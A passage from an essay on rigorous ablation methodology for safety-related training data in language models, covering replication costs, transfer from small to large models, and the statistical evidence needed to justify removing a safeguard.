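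The objection is weaker for post-training, because researchers can start every run from the same saved model. Ai2 publishes its intermediate models and data, so Goodfire could repeat Olmo's preference training without paying for the earlier training stages. Finding suspicious examples can also be cheap. In the OLMo 2 study, scoring the whole data set cost about $30 with a simple classifier on the model's activations, $320 with a gradient-based method, and $500 with a language model as judge. The classifier also found the most useful set of 30,000 pairs.

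Goodfire has proposed training for only a few steps and then exaggerating the difference between the new model and the old one, so that rare side effects become visible early. This can suggest which behaviours to measure before researchers do full training runs, but it can't replace a comparison between finished models.

### The objection from engineering

A developer choosing between two recipes might not care why one is safer. If the safer recipe is just as capable, the developer can use it without knowing whether an ingredient works through refusals, values or better reading comprehension.

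To choose a training recipe, developers need to know at most whether an ingredient contributes, not how it works. But an ingredient's net effect is always measured on particular tests. Ettinger and colleagues found that the best amount of preference data depended on the task. Scores on a hard mathematics competition were still improving at amounts where scores on logic puzzles and general instructions had begun to fall, so a different set of tests would have led to a different recipe.

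Measuring only the net effect also misses better options. Someone who compared Olmo 3 7B before and after preference training would have seen capability rise by 9 points and harmful answers by 1.2 points, and would reasonably have kept the data. The developer had to look inside the data set to discover that removing 5% of it kept the capability gain and more than halved the harmful answers.

Net effects also change when the recipe changes. Plaut found that safety training in agents persisted through later helpfulness training, unlike in earlier work. A developer relying on the earlier results might have repeated an agent's safety training unnecessarily, while one who applied Plaut's result to a chatbot might have skipped a repeat that was needed. Developers change their recipes constantly, so they often need to know more than which of two fixed recipes did better.

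### The objection from scale

Most careful ablations use small models. If their results don't carry over to large ones, making them more rigorous may seem pointless.

A short calculation shows when that would be true. Let q be the probability that a small experiment correctly identifies the safer of two recipes, and t the probability that the same recipe is safer at large scale. If errors in the two steps are independent, the experiment gives the right answer for the large model with probability

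qt + (1 − q)(1 − t)

In Chang and colleagues' data, comparing one small model from each recipe gave the right order about 77% of the time. If the small-scale order has an 80% chance of holding at large scale, such a comparison predicts the large-scale order correctly 66% of the time. Using enough seeds to make the small-scale order nearly certain raises this to about 80%. If the small-scale order has only a 50% chance of holding, the prediction is correct 50% of the time, however rigorous the small experiment is.

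So the objection succeeds only if transfer is close to chance. The Goodfire results suggest that it can be much better than that. Removing 5% of the pairs reduced harmful answers in all four models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The size of the reduction transferred much less well: it varied from 28% to 75%. Four models are too few to estimate t, and all four used similar methods, but a developer could reasonably expect the same filter to help a fifth model.

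If an effect has been carefully replicated in small models but disappears in a large one, something about scale or the new recipe has changed it, and researchers can look for the reason. But if the small result came from one run of each recipe, there may never have been an effect. A team that can do only one large run should therefore first use repeated small runs to establish whether the effect is real, then write down a prediction and use the large run to test it.

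### When a weak claim is enough

A developer choosing which of two finished models to release only needs to know which one is safer. It doesn't matter whether that model is safer because of a better recipe or a lucky seed, because users will get that particular model. Weak evidence can also justify adding an ingredient that takes little compute and is easy to remove, provided it doesn't reduce capability or increase over-refusal, since a useless ingredient would waste only some computing time.

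Dropping a safeguard requires a different standard of evidence. Suppose a developer trains three models with a safety data set and three without it, and the average attack success rate is exactly the same for both groups. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about 9 points in each direction. Showing with 95% confidence that removing the data raises the rate by less than 2 points would take about 23 runs of each recipe, even if the averages were again equal.

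Rare failures are even easier to miss. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million similar requests from users.

Testing removals one at a time isn't enough, because safeguards can be redundant. The developer should train a model on the exact recipe that will replace the old one, with every planned removal made at once, and test it before and after the kind of fine-tuning that customers will apply.

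Removing a safeguard is therefore much harder to justify than adding one, and for most data sets, gathering the evidence to justify removal will take more resources than keeping the data. For example, leaving out the roughly 4% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples that concern safety would save little and carry an unknown risk.
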